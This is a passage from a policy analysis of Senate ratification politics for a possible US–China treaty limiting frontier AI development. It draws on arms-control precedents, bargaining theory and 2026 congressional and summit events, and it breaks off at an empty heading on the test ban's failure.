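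Carter's decision to cancel the B-1 bomber is the nearest precedent in these cases. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance called it politically damaging because opponents saw it as evidence that Carter was soft on defence and practised "unilateral" arms control. They later argued that SALT II would worsen the imbalance his earlier decisions had created. A president who had halted AI at home could expect the same attack.

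A president might soften that attack by halting American development on the grounds that American laboratories could lose control of their own models, which is a danger regardless of China's intentions. That would show fear of the technology rather than trust in a rival. But it would not show that China would keep its word, so the president would still need an endorser.

A halt could also lead hawks to demand less in return for their votes, because those who expected the halt to last would give up little more by ratifying the treaty and would risk less if China cheated.

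The invented Senate can show which effect is larger. Without a halt, each hawk values no restraint at 8 and the treaty at 3, so a side payment has to be worth at least 5 to win the hawk's vote. If there is a halt, and Congress will repeal it with probability *p* if the treaty fails, rejecting the treaty is worth 8*p* to the hawk, and the side payment has to be worth at least 8*p* − 3. When *p* is 0.4, this is only 0.2.

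The halt might also make hawks trust the president less, or erode the American lead, so that they value the treaty at 2 instead of 3. The price would then be 8*p* − 2. At a *p* of 0.4 it is 1.2, still far below 5, but at a *p* of 0.9 it is 5.2. In this example, the halt raises the price overall only if hawks think repeal is very likely.

A president may also have used up the available concessions to pass the halt. If Congress had tightened chip controls and increased military spending in the same law, hawks would already have both and could ask for something else. Kreps and colleagues note that an endorser cannot credibly promise to make no further demands after the president signs a treaty. The president could make some concessions take effect only if the Senate approved the treaty. The model assumes such an arrangement, with the treaty and the concessions taking effect together or not at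 all.

### Hawks who disagree with one another

On December 6, 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed that the United States immediately stop developing its most advanced models, building new data centres and selling powerful chips to China. *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) reports that she described limits on AI as a pressing matter of national security. She also proposed a joint congressional committee on AI safety, modelled on the one Congress established for atomic energy in 1946.

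Slotkin has the background of a possible endorser. She worked on policy at the Pentagon and sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to ChinaTalk's June interview with her. She and seven other Democrats had also condemned Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China as a "national security failure", according to her office's *Slotkin, Colleagues, Voice Opposition to President Trump's Authorization to Sell NVIDIA H200*.

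Trump takes almost the opposite position. He opposes restrictions on American developers and wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as Roll Call reported. His administration also authorised the chip sales that Slotkin wants to stop. Dodge and Hochberg agree with Trump about restrictions at home and with Slotkin about chips. All of them say they want to keep China from gaining the advantage, but they disagree about how.

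Slotkin's plan partly addresses the worry about losing the lead, because China would find it harder to catch up without American chips. But it would restrain American companies before China had promised anything. Her support for a treaty would probably reassure Democrats from competitive states more than it would the 11th Republican, since she told Popli that Republicans had had their chance on AI and had done "absolutely nothing".

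Other senators combine these concerns differently:

- Mark Warner, the Democrat who sponsored a bill on access to unreleased models, said in March that a moratorium on data centres would be "idiocy" and would give China an edge (Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026)). Six months later he was arguing that the country could have stronger safety rules without losing the race, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026).
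- Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, pressed the White House for more oversight because AI-enabled attacks could hit hospitals and electric grids, according to Gold (2026), in *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*.
- Elizabeth Warren signed the September letter that asked Trump for an agreement with China. On the same day, she appeared with Chuck Schumer as Democrats pressed Trump over chip exports (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026)).

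Steve Bannon, a nationalist and former Trump adviser, joined Bernie Sanders that month in urging the government to slow the AI race (Oliphant, 2026, *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*). Bannon has no vote in the Senate, but support from people like him could protect a Republican senator in a primary.

These divisions give a president some choice. If one hawk refuses, another may accept, as Corker did after Kyl. But a concession that wins one senator could lose another, or make China less willing to sign.

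### What hawks might ask for

In return for support, Carter and Obama mainly offered military programmes that their treaties did not limit. This table lists the most likely equivalents for AI. The entries are inferences, not demands that senators have made in return for a treaty.

| Side payment | Whom it might win | How it could damage the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter controls on chip sales to China | Slotkin, and hawks who want to deny China technology | China might refuse to sign, or build more of its own chips where inspectors cannot count them |
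| More money or freedom for military AI | The military chiefs and members of the armed services committees | The Pentagon could continue the research that the treaty was supposed to stop, and China would want the same freedom |
| Stricter verification | Senators who expect China to cheat | China might refuse access, and its inspectors would also learn American secrets |
| Cyber defence for hospitals and power grids | Young, and others worried about attacks | Little, unless defenders demand new frontier models |

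Military AI is the most dangerous concession to offer security hawks. New bombers did not undo a limit on missiles, because inspectors could tell a bomber from a missile, but a frontier model trained for the Pentagon might do everything a banned commercial model could. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading countries and companies could require military systems to use distinct hardware or safety protocols, which would make them easier to recognise. That might help inspectors enforce a narrow exemption, but it would not make a forbidden model less capable. Ships, missiles and other conventional weapons would be safer concessions, although they would cost more and might alarm China too.

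A broad military exemption could also lose votes among the treaty's supporters. In 1979, three senators warned Carter against building up weapons that SALT II did not cover. In the invented Senate, if an exemption won over two hawks but drove away three members of the safety bloc, the treaty would have 64 votes, one fewer than before and three short of the 67 it needs.

The rival's consent may be easier to keep than it seems. Kreps and colleagues found no sign that Moscow objected to the military spending that Carter and Obama offered during ratification. But that spending took nothing from Moscow, whereas chip controls would directly hurt China. Extending existing controls would probably do less harm than adding new ones after the two governments had agreed on a text.

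Even the 17 senators who asked Trump for an agreement wanted technological means of checking compliance, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, and hawks would probably want more. The president could offer them larger budgets for satellites and intelligence agencies, which could monitor China without its permission and without opening American laboratories to foreign inspectors. These methods might find a large undeclared data centre, but they would reveal less about what its computers were doing.

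Cyber defence looks like the safest concession. Hospitals and utilities could use existing models to find and repair flaws in their software without either country having to reopen the treaty. But attackers could improve faster than the permitted models. Dodge and Hochberg argue that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one, and hawks who agreed would then want an exception for defensive models. A model that is good at finding flaws can also help to exploit them, so that exception could become as damaging as one for the Pentagon.

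## How leaders use domestic constraints in negotiations

Hawks make an AI treaty harder to ratify, but a president can also use them as leverage in negotiations with China. If Chinese negotiators believe that only a treaty with strict inspections can win 67 Senate votes, they may accept strict inspections rather than lose the treaty. Political scientists call this tactic hand-tying. A unilateral halt would help a president use it only if China's behaviour affected how long the halt lasted.

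### Schelling and the Panama Canal

The economist Thomas Schelling described the tactic in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in a passage that Putnam quotes. He wrote that a negotiator's power often rests on "a manifest inability to make concessions and meet demands". A president who is free to concede will face pressure to do so, because the other government expects him to give way rather than let the talks fail. His refusal is more convincing if a law forbids the concession and Congress will not be meeting to change it. Schelling also recognized that the other government may be unable to accept the fixed position, in which case the talks fail.

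Weak leaders can use the tactic as well. In the 1954 talks over Trieste, a city that Italy and Yugoslavia both claimed, the Italian government warned that it could lose an election unless it gained something there. The British negotiator recalled that the Italians gave this warning two or three times and that it nearly always worked.

Jimmy Carter's administration made a similar argument in its talks with Panama. The secretary of state told the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the new canal treaty. Carter wrote to Omar Torrijos, Panama's military ruler, that further American concessions would seriously threaten ratification. The warning was believable because 38 senators, more than enough to block a treaty, had sponsored a 1975 resolution against giving up control of the canal. Panama's negotiators had asked for about $1 billion at the start and large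 payments every year. They settled mainly for a share of the canal's tolls, which Carter could offer without asking Congress for money.

Carter had used the Senate's 67-vote threshold to get better terms from Panama in the canal negotiations. He had not exaggerated the difficulty, since the Senate approved each of the two treaties by only 68 to 32 in the spring of 1978. The narrow margin also gave individual senators leverage over Carter. Dennis DeConcini, a first-term Democrat, used it to obtain a condition that let the United States use force inside Panama to reopen the canal. Torrijos nearly rejected the treaty over this condition, and Senate leaders had to add a statement to the second treaty disclaiming any right to intervene in Panama's internal affairs.

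American officials also feared that delay could bring Torrijos down, and Carter's national security adviser thought Panama would be an impossible negotiating partner without him. Hand-tying worked here partly because the Americans did not press their advantage as far as they might have.

### A sharp edge to the win-set

The tactic works only if the other government believes that the legislature will ratify the proposed deal but reject a slightly worse one. Putnam called a win-set with this property "kinky", because the chance of ratification falls sharply at one point instead of declining gradually.

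An invented example shows why the sharp fall matters. Suppose China can press for strict or loose inspections. A ratified treaty is worth 40 to China with strict inspections and 50 with loose ones, and a rejected treaty is worth nothing.

| Treaty | Chance of ratification if it declines gradually | Expected value to China | Chance of ratification if it falls sharply | Expected value to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
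| Strict inspections | 90% | 36 | 90% | 36 |
| Loose inspections | 80% | 40 | 10% | 5 |

China should hold out for loose inspections if the chance of ratification falls gradually as inspections loosen, and accept strict ones if it falls sharply. But if Chinese leaders thought even the strict treaty had only a 10 percent chance of ratification, its expected value to them would be 4, and they would have little reason to make concessions for it.

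Before the Bonn summit of 1978, Carter tried to give West Germany this impression of Congress. He sent Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, to Bonn, and then discussed his political problems with Helmut Schmidt privately and at length. Schmidt came to believe that Carter could not end American oil price controls immediately but could do so by 1981.

Putnam thought a leader's claim that the legislature will accept only certain terms is more believable when those terms fall at a conspicuous point, such as an even split. In an AI treaty, equal limits on both countries would be an obvious candidate, and easier to defend in the Senate than a complicated ratio. A leader can also demonstrate the constraint by submitting a trial agreement and letting the legislature reject it, though other governments may then stop negotiating.

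Congress can help by making its behaviour more predictable. After it refused to abolish the American Selling Price, a customs rule that American negotiators had promised to end, other governments became wary of trading concessions with Washington. A 1974 trade law therefore guaranteed a vote without amendments. It also set up committees where business groups advised the negotiators and so learned what the country would have to give up to meet their demands. The Senate could adopt a similar procedure for an AI treaty that met minimum terms, although it could not promise the result of the vote.

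### What the tests found

Later research supports hand-tying less than the Panama story does. Peter Evans and colleagues collected eleven case studies, which were the broadest early test of the theory. Evans judged that the tactic made sense in principle, but that leaders seldom tried it deliberately and seldom gained much when they did. They more often tried to loosen the constraints on them, presumably because a leader with tied hands also loses control at home. Because scholars chose the eleven cases for their interest, they cannot show how often hand-tying works in general.

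Game theory helps explain the disappointing record. In standard bargaining models, a constraint changes the outcome only if it rules out the deal the leaders would otherwise have made. If Washington and Beijing would have agreed to inspect 50 data centres, a Senate that insisted on at least 40 would make no difference, but one that insisted on at least 60 could raise the number if China would accept it.

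The other government must also know that the constraint exists. Keisuke Iida, who added uncertainty to these models in the 1990s, showed that this matters because any negotiator can claim to have a difficult legislature, so the claim alone proves little. If the leader also misjudges the legislature, the two governments can sign a treaty that then fails to be ratified. Asking senators beforehand what they would accept may not solve the problem, because senators who expect their answers to affect the talks have a reason to exaggerate their demands.

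In Jongryn Mo's study of domestic vetoes, a country may gain by giving a veto to a group that wants somewhat tougher terms than its leader does. If the group wants something very different, it can block agreements that would benefit most of the country. A US senator who wants stricter inspections could therefore strengthen the president's position, but one who opposes any treaty could not.

Ahmer Tarar (2001) examined talks in which both leaders face domestic constraints, and found that one side's constraint can offset the other's. Suppose, as in the earlier example of Putnam's line, that China would ratify anything from 0 to 60 and the United States anything from 30 to 100. The midpoint of the possible deals is 45. If the Senate then rejects anything below 40, the midpoint rises to 50. If China's leaders respond by refusing anything above 50, it returns to 45. Neither country has gained,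 and the range of possible deals has shrunk from 30 points to 10.

Domestic constraints can also leave no agreement that both sides could ratify. Before their war in 1982, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements on the Falkland Islands, but domestic politics in one country or the other defeated each of them. Argentina's military government still had to choose to invade, so Putnam went too far in saying that war became virtually inevitable once it was clear that the two countries' win-sets (the agreements each could ratify at home) did not overlap.

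### Byrd–Hagel and the Kyoto Protocol

In July 1997, five months before governments met in Kyoto to conclude a climate treaty, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Byrd and the Republican Chuck Hagel. The senators opposed signing any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that required new emission limits from rich countries without also setting specific limits for developing countries over the same period. The resolution seemed a nearly ideal constraint because it was public, precise and unanimous.

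The Senate resolution did not persuade the developing countries. In 1995 the United States had agreed in Berlin that the coming treaty would place no new commitments on them, and China, India and others held the Americans to that. The resolution had no legal force, and other governments could see that the Clinton administration wanted a deal. Vice President Al Gore flew to Kyoto and told American negotiators to be more flexible. They agreed to cut emissions to 7 percent below the 1990 level, while developing countries accepted no limits. The Americans won rules that let countries trade emission permits, but these did not meet the Senate's terms.

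The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol in November 1998. Bill Clinton said he would not submit it to the Senate until important developing countries took part meaningfully, and he never did. George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001. The government had announced a limit on what it would accept and then signed a treaty outside that limit, which must have made it easier for other governments to discount later American warnings about the Senate.

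The 95 votes also hid disagreement. Some senators wanted to block any climate treaty, while others, such as John Kerry, wanted a stronger one that included more countries. Byrd later complained that opponents were using his resolution as an excuse to abandon negotiations. A unanimous Senate resolution on AI could hide a similar division, and Chinese negotiators would have to guess which senators would vote for a treaty if China met the stated terms.

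Rich countries could agree to the Kyoto climate treaty even though it set no limits for China, but an AI treaty without Chinese limits would have little purpose. A president would therefore find it harder to sign an AI treaty that ignored the Senate's main demand, which should help ratification. A president would be more likely to make the mistake of accepting equal limits with inspections too weak to satisfy the pivotal senator.

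### Why a halt does not tie the president's hands

Congress can pass a halt that the president cannot lift alone, but such a halt restricts American companies, not the concessions the president may offer China. Chinese negotiators could not infer from it that the Senate would reject weak inspections. They might instead infer that the Senate would accept them, since a country that stopped without asking for anything in return may seem willing to accept unfavorable terms.

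A domestic halt helps in bargaining if it might end when China refuses to cooperate. Congress could write that condition into the law with a reciprocity clause, which keeps, tightens or lifts the halt depending on what other countries do. Or support for repeal could grow strong enough that China expects American laboratories to restart. In either case, the president could offer Beijing a choice between a treaty and renewed competition.

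A reciprocity clause could also ease a conflict in the earlier invented example. Chinese leaders would sign only if they thought the chance of the Americans restarting after a Chinese refusal was above 0.6. The hawks would ratify only if they thought the chance of repeal after a Senate rejection was below 0.375. With an unconditional halt, these were the same probability, *p*, so no value met both conditions.

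A law could make a restart more likely after a Chinese refusal than after a Senate rejection by ending the halt if China refused to sign, but keeping it if China signed and the Senate rejected the treaty. Suppose Chinese leaders then put the chance of a restart after their own refusal at 0.8. Refusing would be worth 9 − 5 × 0.8 = 5 to them, less than the 6 they place on the treaty. If the hawks put the chance of repeal after a Senate rejection at 0.3, rejecting the treaty would be worth 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 to them, less than the 3 they place on it, so both countries would accept. The chance of repeal could not be zero, because Congress could still repeal the halt after the Senate rejected the treaty.

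### The same threat makes promises less believable

If Congress is close to repealing the halt, Chinese leaders have reason to wonder how long a treaty would last. American courts apply a later statute over an earlier treaty when the two conflict. Congress could therefore let training resume at home while the United States was still bound by the treaty under international law. Chinese leaders would have to weigh that risk of involuntary defection against the threat that had led them to negotiate.

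Putnam expected a government that doubts whether the other side will ratify a deal to demand more in return for its own concessions. It may even pretend to be unsure. For example, China could ask for access to chips before it accepted inspectors, arguing that it could not rely on Congress.

The other government may also refuse to believe that a broken promise was involuntary. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato promised Richard Nixon that Japan would limit its textile exports, but could not get Japan's industry and officials to agree. Nixon felt betrayed, and the dispute damaged relations for two years. An American president who failed to get an AI treaty ratified could expect similar suspicion in Beijing, particularly if he or she had advertised having little control over the Senate.

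Campaigning at home to make the threat believable can make a compromise harder to ratify. A president might spend a year telling voters that China was exploiting American restraint, which would convince Beijing that the halt was in danger. But the same voters might then reject a compromise with China because, as Putnam warned, such campaigns can change public opinion irreversibly.

Foreign leaders may also dislike meeting a condition in public. In 1974 Congress passed the Jackson-Vanik amendment, which made normal trade with the Soviet Union depend on freer emigration. Moscow had privately given Henry Kissinger assurances about emigration, but in January 1975 it rejected the trade agreement rather than accept the terms openly. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, although the decline had begun before the law passed. A public deadline for China to match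 an American halt could provoke the same reaction, because compliance would look like submission. Private terms would be easier for Beijing to accept, but the president could not point to them as a limit that Congress had set.

### Foreign pressure and Chinese praise

Foreign governments can also influence the domestic debate directly. Putnam called this reverberation, and explained that it happens because people may think offending other countries will have bad consequences later, and because messages from abroad can persuade the undecided or encourage a minority. In 1978, one German who had been reluctant to support an economic stimulus explained that even the Bank for International Settlements, a cautious organisation of central bankers, had come to favour the idea.

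Reverberation can also be negative, when foreign pressure causes a backlash. Putnam thought this was rarer, partly because governments keep quiet when they expect their pressure to backfire. He thought a backlash was more likely when the pressure came from an adversary, and that helpful persuasion was more common in economic talks than in military ones. Both points suggest that Chinese praise for an American halt would reduce support for it. Few voters in the America's New Majority Project poll trusted the Chinese Communist Party much, and opponents of a halt could easily quote a Chinese official's praise in an advertisement.

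The damage might be limited, judging by the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s, which called for both superpowers to stop building nuclear weapons. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had also proposed a freeze, and Ronald Reagan said in 1982 that foreign agents were helping the American movement. Voters still supported a freeze in eight of the nine states that held referendums that November, and the House passed a resolution for one in May 1983. But a one-sided American halt would be more vulnerable to the charge that it served a rival, because the freeze campaign sought limits on both countries.

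Chinese leaders who wanted the halt to last would therefore do better to stop a large training project of their own than to congratulate Washington. Praise from allies such as Britain or Japan would be less risky, but it might not impress senators who distrust international commitments in general.

Side payments can come from abroad as well as from the president, so China could also help a treaty through trade. Chinese soybean purchases could matter to Republican senators from farm states, some of whom might be close to the pivotal position. George Chen, a consultant quoted in Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), thought a farm deal could help Trump politically after his party's losses in the midterms. But China has kept only some of its earlier promises of this kind. It will probably buy as many soybeans in 2026 as it promised, but most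 of the other farm purchases it agreed to have not happened, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

### Whether Beijing can claim constraints

Putnam doubted that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship could use domestic opposition as an excuse. In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss described an exception in China. The Chinese government can usually stop nationalist protests early, but they become harder to stop as they grow, and the protesters may turn on the government itself. Leaders who allow protests take a risk that makes a hard line abroad more believable, and they can show that they want to compromise by preventing protests.

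Weiss compared two crises between China and the United States. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Chinese authorities let students demonstrate outside American diplomatic buildings. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, they kept students off the streets. Weiss interpreted this as a sign that Beijing wanted to protect the relationship.

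Chinese people seem unlikely to protest in the streets against limits on training large models. They might protest against foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres, especially if they saw the inspections as an American demand. Angry comments online would be weaker evidence than street protests that public opinion constrains the government, because censors can remove comments at little risk to the government. Chinese negotiators could also say that the military would not accept inspections, but foreigners would have no good way to check this.

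Beijing can also strengthen its position by making concessions slowly, which does not require it to claim domestic opposition. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official quoted by AsiaOne, said China had learned to carry out its side of a promise step by step. This protects China against a change in American policy and leaves it with concessions to withhold if Congress becomes more hostile.

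### The Trump–Xi summit of September 2026

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September with AI on the agenda. Before the meeting, *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) reported that officials expected to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks, a proposal for American and Chinese laboratories to share intelligence on threats, and American complaints that Chinese companies copied American models.

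The U.S. and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also created a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, with another exchange due by November. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each government would have to tell the other.

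Trump and Xi did not announce any limit on AI development, or the mutual pause that 17 Democratic senators had asked Trump to consider. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. Sarah Kreps, who co-wrote the study of the ratification premium, told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but that they valued AI so much in global competition that strong joint action was very difficult (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

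No public record shows either leader telling the other that domestic politics ruled out a concession on AI, though they may have done so in private. Kratsios was stating the administration's own preference. Trump also had little reason to mention a Senate vote, because an incident channel doesn't need one.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, two weeks after Republicans lost the Senate, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", Ng reported. A president who wanted to use domestic constraints as leverage would instead have stressed how much depended on Congress. Trump negotiates on his personal authority, which makes small agreements easier to reach but gives China no reason to offer more to satisfy American senators.

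### Congress and the chip controls

Limits on chip exports would be the most natural constraint for an American negotiator to cite, because members of both parties support them. A bill by Republican Tom Cotton would require advanced chips to include location tracking, and a House committee approved a similar version by 42 to 0. Another bill, by Republican Pete Ricketts, would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Republicans had agreed to add both to the annual defence bill, according to Roll Call. A president could plausibly tell Xi that Congress would never allow the chip sales China wants without a large concession in return.

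The administration has publicly done almost the opposite, trying to preserve the president's discretion while Democrats tried to limit it. In November, as the chip legislation gained support, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was unnecessary because existing rules only needed enforcement. *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) also cites a Bloomberg report that the bill could pass within weeks. Chuck Schumer had complained in September that Trump was negotiating away export controls, and Elizabeth Warren wanted Congress to set the policy rather than leave it to talks with China.

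The administration did tighten the rules itself. On November 16 the Commerce Department required licences to export advanced chips to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. It also required them for data centres that wanted to offer large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. But the president can relax a rule his own officials wrote, so it is weaker than a statute as evidence that he cannot concede.

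Pressure from Congress has not visibly produced better terms either. Beijing threatened to retaliate against the new curbs and was in no hurry to meet American demands, according to analysts cited by AsiaOne. They reasoned that holding back concessions gives China leverage if Washington becomes tougher. China may also see little point in making concessions in exchange for a presidential promise that Congress could soon override.

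A statute restricting chip sales to China would make the constraint more believable, but it would also take away something the president could trade. If China wanted access to chips in return for inspections, the president would have to ask Congress to change the law, and the treaty would need the votes of senators who had passed that law. Those senators could agree in advance to relax the controls once inspectors had confirmed that China was complying. The president could then refuse to sell chips before that point and still offer China a reason to accept the inspectors.

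## Arms treaties that followed unilateral restraint

The United States has several times stopped testing or making a weapon before any treaty required it to. The Senate later voted on four treaties on those weapons, approving three and rejecting one. These votes are the closest precedents for an AI treaty that follows a halt at home, although none of the earlier halts stopped private companies from developing their main product.

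### Nuclear tests in the atmosphere

In the autumn of 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower suspended American nuclear tests for a year while diplomats in Geneva discussed a permanent ban. Britain also stopped, as did the Soviet Union after two final tests in early November. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior military officers, and Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, had argued against stopping. They feared that the Soviet Union would test secretly underground while American weapons laboratories lost their skills.

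Eisenhower let his promise not to test expire at the end of 1959, but the United States still did not test. The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, and exploded more than 50 devices in about two months, including the largest bomb ever. The series must have taken months to prepare, so Soviet officials were probably planning it during the talks. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests in April 1962. By then President John F. Kennedy had said that the country should never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

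Kennedy made a narrower offer on June 10, 1963, when he pledged not to test in the atmosphere as long as no other country did. He gave up little, because the last American series of atmospheric tests had ended seven months earlier. The United States could also detect Soviet tests in the atmosphere without sending inspectors. According to the Arms Control Association, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev replied on July 2 that a ban limited to the atmosphere, outer space and water would avoid the dispute over inspections. Negotiators agreed on a text later that month. Kennedy's pledge may have helped, but the two governments had already arranged the talks.

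Kennedy still had to satisfy the military. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the government kept testing underground, maintained its laboratories, stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests and got better at detecting foreign tests. *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997) reports that Kennedy overcame the doubts of Everett Dirksen, the Senate's Republican leader, only by accepting these four safeguards. The Foreign Relations Committee heard more than 40 witnesses. On September 24, after almost three weeks of debate, the Senate approved the treaty by 80 to 19, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

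Senators could have rejected the treaty and relied on Kennedy's pledge, which already stopped atmospheric tests and was easier to withdraw. But the events of 1961 had given them reason to distrust informal promises, and the treaty did little to restrict the laboratories, which could still test underground. The United States conducted most of its nuclear tests after 1963.

### Biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for any other country. A six-month review had found they gave the United States no compelling military advantage. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) reports that the National Security Council overwhelmingly agreed the weapons were unnecessary. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep some ability to retaliate in kind, but the country already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack.

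American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a large scale, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. The same article suggests that defence planners feared hostile Third World countries would acquire them as a cheap answer to the American nuclear arsenal. If so, giving up the weapons at home achieved only part of what Washington wanted, and a treaty could discourage other countries from building them.

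Nixon's announcement was meant to help two treaties win Senate approval: a new convention on biological weapons and the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The Senate approved neither during his first term, as the Office of the Historian notes. Senators on the Foreign Relations Committee wanted more restraint, and the committee held back both treaties because the administration insisted that the protocol still allowed tear gas and herbicides, which American forces had used in Vietnam. Gerald Ford's administration gave up most first uses of tear gas and herbicides in war, and the Senate approved both treaties unanimously in December 1974.

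By then, ratifying the convention required the United States to give up almost nothing. Iklé, in *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, told senators that the government had already destroyed its entire stockpile and converted its biological warfare facilities to peaceful uses. Senators accepted a treaty without inspections, banning a weapon the United States had already decided it did not need.

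### Chemical weapons and the chemical industry

The United States also stopped producing chemical weapons in 1969, but it kept its stocks. Ronald Reagan wanted new nerve-gas weapons, and in 1983 his vice president, George H. W. Bush, twice broke Senate ties in their favour. The House kept refusing the money. In 1985 Congress allowed new production under conditions and ordered the destruction of the old stocks. Production resumed in December 1987, after an 18-year halt, and ended in 1990, when Bush, by then president, reached an agreement with Moscow.

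In 1991 Bush gave up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons and promised to destroy all remaining stocks once a treaty took effect. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opposed the treaty, complained that this "unilateral concession" and another on inspections had put the negotiations on a fast track.

The Chemical Weapons Convention asked other countries to do what the United States was already doing. Parachini (1997), in *U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC*, counted this among the treaty's advantages, along with its origins under two Republican presidents and the support of most military leaders. Krepon and colleagues note that some critics called the treaty unilateral disarmament, but that no senator demanded that the United States resume making nerve gas.

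Even with these advantages, the treaty nearly failed. Bill Clinton submitted it in November 1993 but did little to promote it before Democrats lost the Senate a year later. In September 1996 Bob Dole, Clinton's opponent in the presidential race, ended the first attempt at ratification by writing to the majority leader, Trent Lott, that he had reservations.

By April 1997 the election was over, and the treaty was about to take effect with or without the United States. Countries that stayed outside would face limits on trade in certain chemicals, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that American companies could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports. The chemical industry had opposed the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s, but a speech in the Congressional Record names the association among three trade groups that had repeatedly asked the Senate to approve this treaty. Parachini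 thought that few senators could dismiss the industry's lobbyists without considering the political consequences.

Fear of losing existing customers seems enough to explain the companies' support for the treaty, though a second Heritage Foundation paper suggested that they hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. The halt at home did not create this lobby, because the companies sold ordinary chemicals and a ban on making weapons cost them very little. Like the HFC producers, they wanted access to export markets, and they would probably have supported the treaty even if the government had never stopped making nerve gas.

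The administration also made concessions. The Senate's resolution contained 28 conditions but left out five that would have prevented Clinton from ratifying, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*. One of the 28 was the ban on taking samples abroad, which Congress repeated in the implementing law. Krepon and colleagues write that it came mostly from White House staff, who offered it before Republicans had insisted on it. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, would not allow a vote unless Clinton merged the independent arms control agency into the State Department (Arms Control Wonk's *How Bob Dole Rescued the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Clinton agreed. Dole then endorsed the treaty, and Lott did the same on the last day of debate. The Senate approved it by 74 to 26, with 29 of the 55 Republicans voting in favor.

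### Seven years without nuclear tests

Congress forced the fourth halt on a reluctant president. In August 1992 the Senate voted 68 to 26 to stop nuclear tests for nine months, then allow up to 15 tests for safety and reliability, and end testing after September 1996 (League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban*). The Reagan Vision's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium* lists a closer Senate vote that year, 55 to 40. Bush signed the limits into law because they were part of a spending bill he supported, according to Spring's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament* (1999). Clinton conducted none of the 15 permitted tests, and in 1996 he signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which permanently bans all nuclear explosions.

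Under the 1992 law, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, the ban on American tests would end if a foreign state tested after September 30, 1996. India and Pakistan both tested in May 1998, which appears to have lifted the ban. When the Senate voted on the treaty in October 1999, the moratorium therefore depended on the president's policy, and a later president could have ended it without asking Congress.

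The Senate's August 1992 vote for a temporary halt to testing was a poor guide to its later vote on the treaty. The halt got 68 votes, or 72 percent of those cast, which is more than the two-thirds needed to approve a treaty. Seven years later the treaty got 48 votes. Republicans had gained about a dozen seats in between, and a permanent ban on all tests went further than the 1992 measure.

The treaty's supporters also misjudged the Senate. By the end of September 1999, Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, had collected promises from 42 Republicans to vote no, eight more than he needed. Democrats did not know this and had been demanding a vote for months, so they accepted Lott's offer of a vote within two weeks. Senators held three days of hearings on the test ban, compared with 23 days of committee hearings on a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, according to the Arms Control Association.

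Once the White House realised it would lose, Clinton asked to postpone the vote. Sixty-two senators, 24 of them Republicans, signed a letter supporting a delay. Lott wanted Clinton to promise not to raise the treaty again during his presidency, and Clinton refused. Any single senator could block a delay, and a few conservatives did. All 55 senators on the Republican side, including one who had recently left the party, then voted to take up the treaty again. The Senate rejected it by 51 to 48, with four Republicans voting for the treaty.

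### Why the test ban failed

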